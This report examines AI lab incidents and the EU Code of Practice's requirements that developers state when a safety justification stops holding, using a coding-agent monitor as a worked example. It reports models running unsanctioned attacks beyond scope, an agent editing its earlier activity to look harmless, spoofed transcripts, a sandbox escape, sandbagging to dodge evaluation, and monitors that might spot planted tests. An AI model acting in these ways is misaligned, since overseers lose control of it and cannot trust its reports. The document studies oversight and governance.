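The incidents don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use. The safeguards were off, the models had been told to break into something, and the runs were long, with between 10 and 34 hours of work in Anthropic's four incidents. One counterexample refutes the claim that "models with safety training stay within scope", but estimating a rate requires a representative sample, and nobody has one. Anthropic also found no sign that the models in its incidents had goals beyond the exercise.

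Concealment matters for Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities, and the evidence on it is mixed. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in its four incidents, but the agent at AISI edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. According to noze, METR's investigators at OpenAI found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, which is a problem for anyone who uses transcripts as the main record of what happened.

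It is also unclear whether newer models are safer. In July Anthropic was encouraged that the latest of its three models had stopped after identifying its target as real. When researchers replayed that run, the model usually carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors in simulations for AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*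 (2026).

Outside scrutiny of Anthropic's incidents depends mostly on METR, which has an agreement to investigate them for an initial eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from before and after the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face incident and the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests on 14 October. The office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

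On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. These investigations could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales under the EU's AI Act.

However, the Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. If it doesn't, the Commission will have little power over the stage of development when companies deliberately run their most capable models without the usual safeguards.

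## The EU Code of Practice: stating when a safety justification stops holding

AISI admitted after its incident that it had been too slow to revisit a judgement about risk. The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) now asks AI developers, in its chapter on safety and security, to write down in advance what would undermine such a judgement.

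The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

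A company that signs the Code must still obey the Act, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that it does. But the European Commission has said that when it enforces the Act for signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code. Companies that haven't signed must show by other means that they comply with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

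The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

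### The justification and the conditions that end it

A developer that follows the Code sends the AI Office a Model Report for each new model. Measure 7.2 requires the report to contain:

1. a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
2. the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold";
3. an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including any part that outside evaluators played.

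Each condition in item 2 is the negation of an assumption. For example, a justification that depends on the monitor being honest stops holding if the monitor is dishonest. Listing every way a justification could fail would therefore mean listing every assumption behind it, but developers only have to list the failures they could reasonably foresee. The Code explicitly calls for assumptions on only two narrower subjects: how people will use the model and build it into products (Measure 7.3), and when the developer expects to have a riskier model (Measure 1.1).

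When one of the conditions comes true, the developer must reassess the risks. If the developer cannot find them acceptable, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

Measure 4.1 covers the safety margin. The developer must define measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, and use them to decide what risk is acceptable. The model must not yet have reached the highest tier. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out the model's full ability, and people or models that get round the safeguards.

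### When the developer must revise the report

Under Measure 7.6, developers must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The measure gives five examples of such grounds, which the table applies to a monitor for a coding agent.

| Ground in Measure 7.6 | Possible trigger for the monitor |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed has come true | The monitor misses five or more of the 1,000 harmful-looking actions that staff plant each month |
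| The model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed | The developer updates the agent, or uses the monitor's reports to train it |
| The model's use has changed | Customers give the agent a kind of work that the planted actions do not cover |
| This model or a similar one has had a serious incident or near miss | A comparable monitor at another company hides a harmful action |
| New developments cast doubt on the tests | Researchers show that such monitors can tell planted actions from real ones |

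Because of the fourth ground, an incident at one company can oblige another to act. For example, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a sandbox, every signatory with a comparable model had reason to check whether its own justification still held.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish updating its report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. A developer acting in good faith may deliver a report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim version that already contains the justification and the conditions.

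Measure 7.6 does not require a developer to take a model off the market while working on an update. The draft safety case for RobotCorp is stricter because its agent cannot merge code until revalidation succeeds.

### An entry for the monitor

Suppose the developer of the coding agent relies on the monitor to keep the risk of losing control of the agent acceptable. "Deployment is safe if the monitor is honest" would be a poor entry in the Model Report, because nobody can measure honesty directly. A better entry might read as follows.

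| Part | Entry | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | If the monitor reports at least 99 percent of the harmful actions it sees, the risk is acceptable. | 7.2 |
| Assumption | The monitor does report at least 99 percent, and it treats real actions as it treats planted ones. | 7.2 |
| Evidence | Staff planted 3,000 actions over three months, and the monitor reported them all. An outside evaluator repeated the test. | 7.3, 7.4 |
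| Safety margin | At 95 percent confidence, the monitor misses at most 0.1 percent of planted actions, a tenth of what the justification allows. | 4.1, 7.2 |
| Triggers | The five in the table above | 7.2, 7.6 |
| Responsible people | The head of agent products is responsible for the monitor. The chief risk officer, who runs no product or research team, decides whether a trigger has occurred. | 8.1 |
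| Response | From that day, a person must approve every action the agent takes, until the chief risk officer signs a new assessment. | 4.2, 5.1 |

The assumptions that the monitor sees every harmful action and that staff stop each one in time would need their own entries.

The threshold of five misses is a compromise between detecting a higher miss rate and avoiding false alarms. If the monitor's miss rate rose to 1 percent, the limit in the justification, it would miss about ten planted actions a month, and the trigger would fire in 97 percent of months. If the rate stayed at 0.1 percent, a false alarm would occur about once in two decades. But this trigger would never detect a dishonest monitor that recognised planted actions, so the entry also needs the last trigger in the list, which depends on somebody doing the research.

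Parts of this entry go beyond what the Code requires. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility among levels of the company, from the board down to operational teams, but does not require anyone to answer for a particular assumption. A company can meet the measure partly by keeping the executive who monitors risk management out of research and product development. The Code also does not require conditions to be observable. A developer could give "the monitor proves unreliable" as a condition without saying how anyone would tell that it had been met.

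### What the Code leaves to the developer

The Code sets no general standard for how strong the evidence must be. The safety margin must be "appropriate", and the developer may estimate a risk in a single word, such as "moderate". Developers choose their own tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The Code sets minimum requirements for the tests. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities and reduce the chance of sandbagging. The more a safety justification depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly developers must test it, so a case that rests on one monitor calls for especially thorough tests of that monitor. Developers must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request. They must bring in independent evaluators unless they search and find none who are qualified.

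A model also needs no outside evaluation for a given risk if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, it must score no higher than the older model on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. A model that sandbagged on the benchmarks might therefore avoid the outside evaluation that could have exposed it. The exemption depends on the older model remaining a safe reference. If it loses that status, the developer has six months to find another reference or assess the newer model in full.

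The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but it need not include the conditions that would end the justification. The chapter also does not require developers to send those conditions to companies that build products on the model, although these companies may be the first to notice that one has been met. In this respect the chapter is weaker than the railway standard, which passes conditions on to whoever must meet them.

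### Grading developers on their assumptions

Outsiders cannot read the Model Reports, but developers publish their general policies on severe risks, known as safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of these frameworks for the organisation SaferAI. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One researcher graded risk governance, another graded everything else, and two more reviewed all the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

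One criterion is whether developers state the assumptions that their "assurance processes", the measures against loss of control, need in order to work. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less, which means they barely mentioned these assumptions or left them out. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 percent. The company acknowledges in its framework that these measures depend on assumptions, for instance about a model's propensities, but does not say which assumptions each measure needs. A developer who described the monitor this way would say that the safeguard depends on how the monitor tends to behave, but not that the monitor has to be honest.

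The rest of Google DeepMind's result is uneven.

| Criterion | Google DeepMind | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| States the assumptions behind measures against loss of control | 50% | Ten at 10% or below |
| Argues that its thresholds and safeguards keep risk tolerable | 50% | None higher |
| Tracks changes in risk from outside the company | 50% | Only one other above 10% |
| Describes how much risk it will tolerate | 10% | Most at 25% or above |
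| Governance of risk, overall | 12% | Median of all 12: 20% |
| All criteria | 20% | Median of all 12: 18% |

The low score for risk tolerance matters for the Code because justifying a risk as acceptable requires a standard of acceptability. Google DeepMind set no such standard for misalignment, explaining that its thresholds there were "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

These grades measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a framework can score well while describing a poor process. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The assumptions criterion covers only loss of control, so it does not show whether developers state what their safeguards against misuse depend on. A framework is a general policy, while an assumption about a particular monitor belongs in a Model Report. The companies may have told the AI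 Office more than they published.

### California's law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The framework must describe what would trigger an update, but the law does not require developers to state the assumptions behind a judgement that a model is safe. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Companies also have a reason to write vague frameworks, because they are harder to violate than precise ones.

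### Checkable assumptions or paperwork

Supporters of duties like those in the Code can argue that a stated condition is much easier to check than a whole safety argument. The AI Office can see that a developer has released a new version of a monitor but hasn't updated the report, without having to decide whether the monitor is honest. Committing to a condition in advance also makes it harder for a developer to explain away an awkward result.

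Critics object that such duties produce documents that nobody verifies. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), points out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Its signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want full enforcement of the Code and more capacity to verify developers' claims, such as test results.

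The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and every developer must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. Suppose ten developers each report on one model twice a year, and the unit repeats one test per risk for each report, with three people spending 20 business days on each test. That would occupy about 22 people full time. The unit could therefore make serious spot checks, but it could not repeat most of the tests behind every report.

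It also matters whether outsiders can tell that a condition has been met. Anyone can see that a company has released a new model, but only its staff would know that the monitor had missed five planted actions. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee could use it to report the five misses, but would have to know that five misses was the condition stated in the Model Report.
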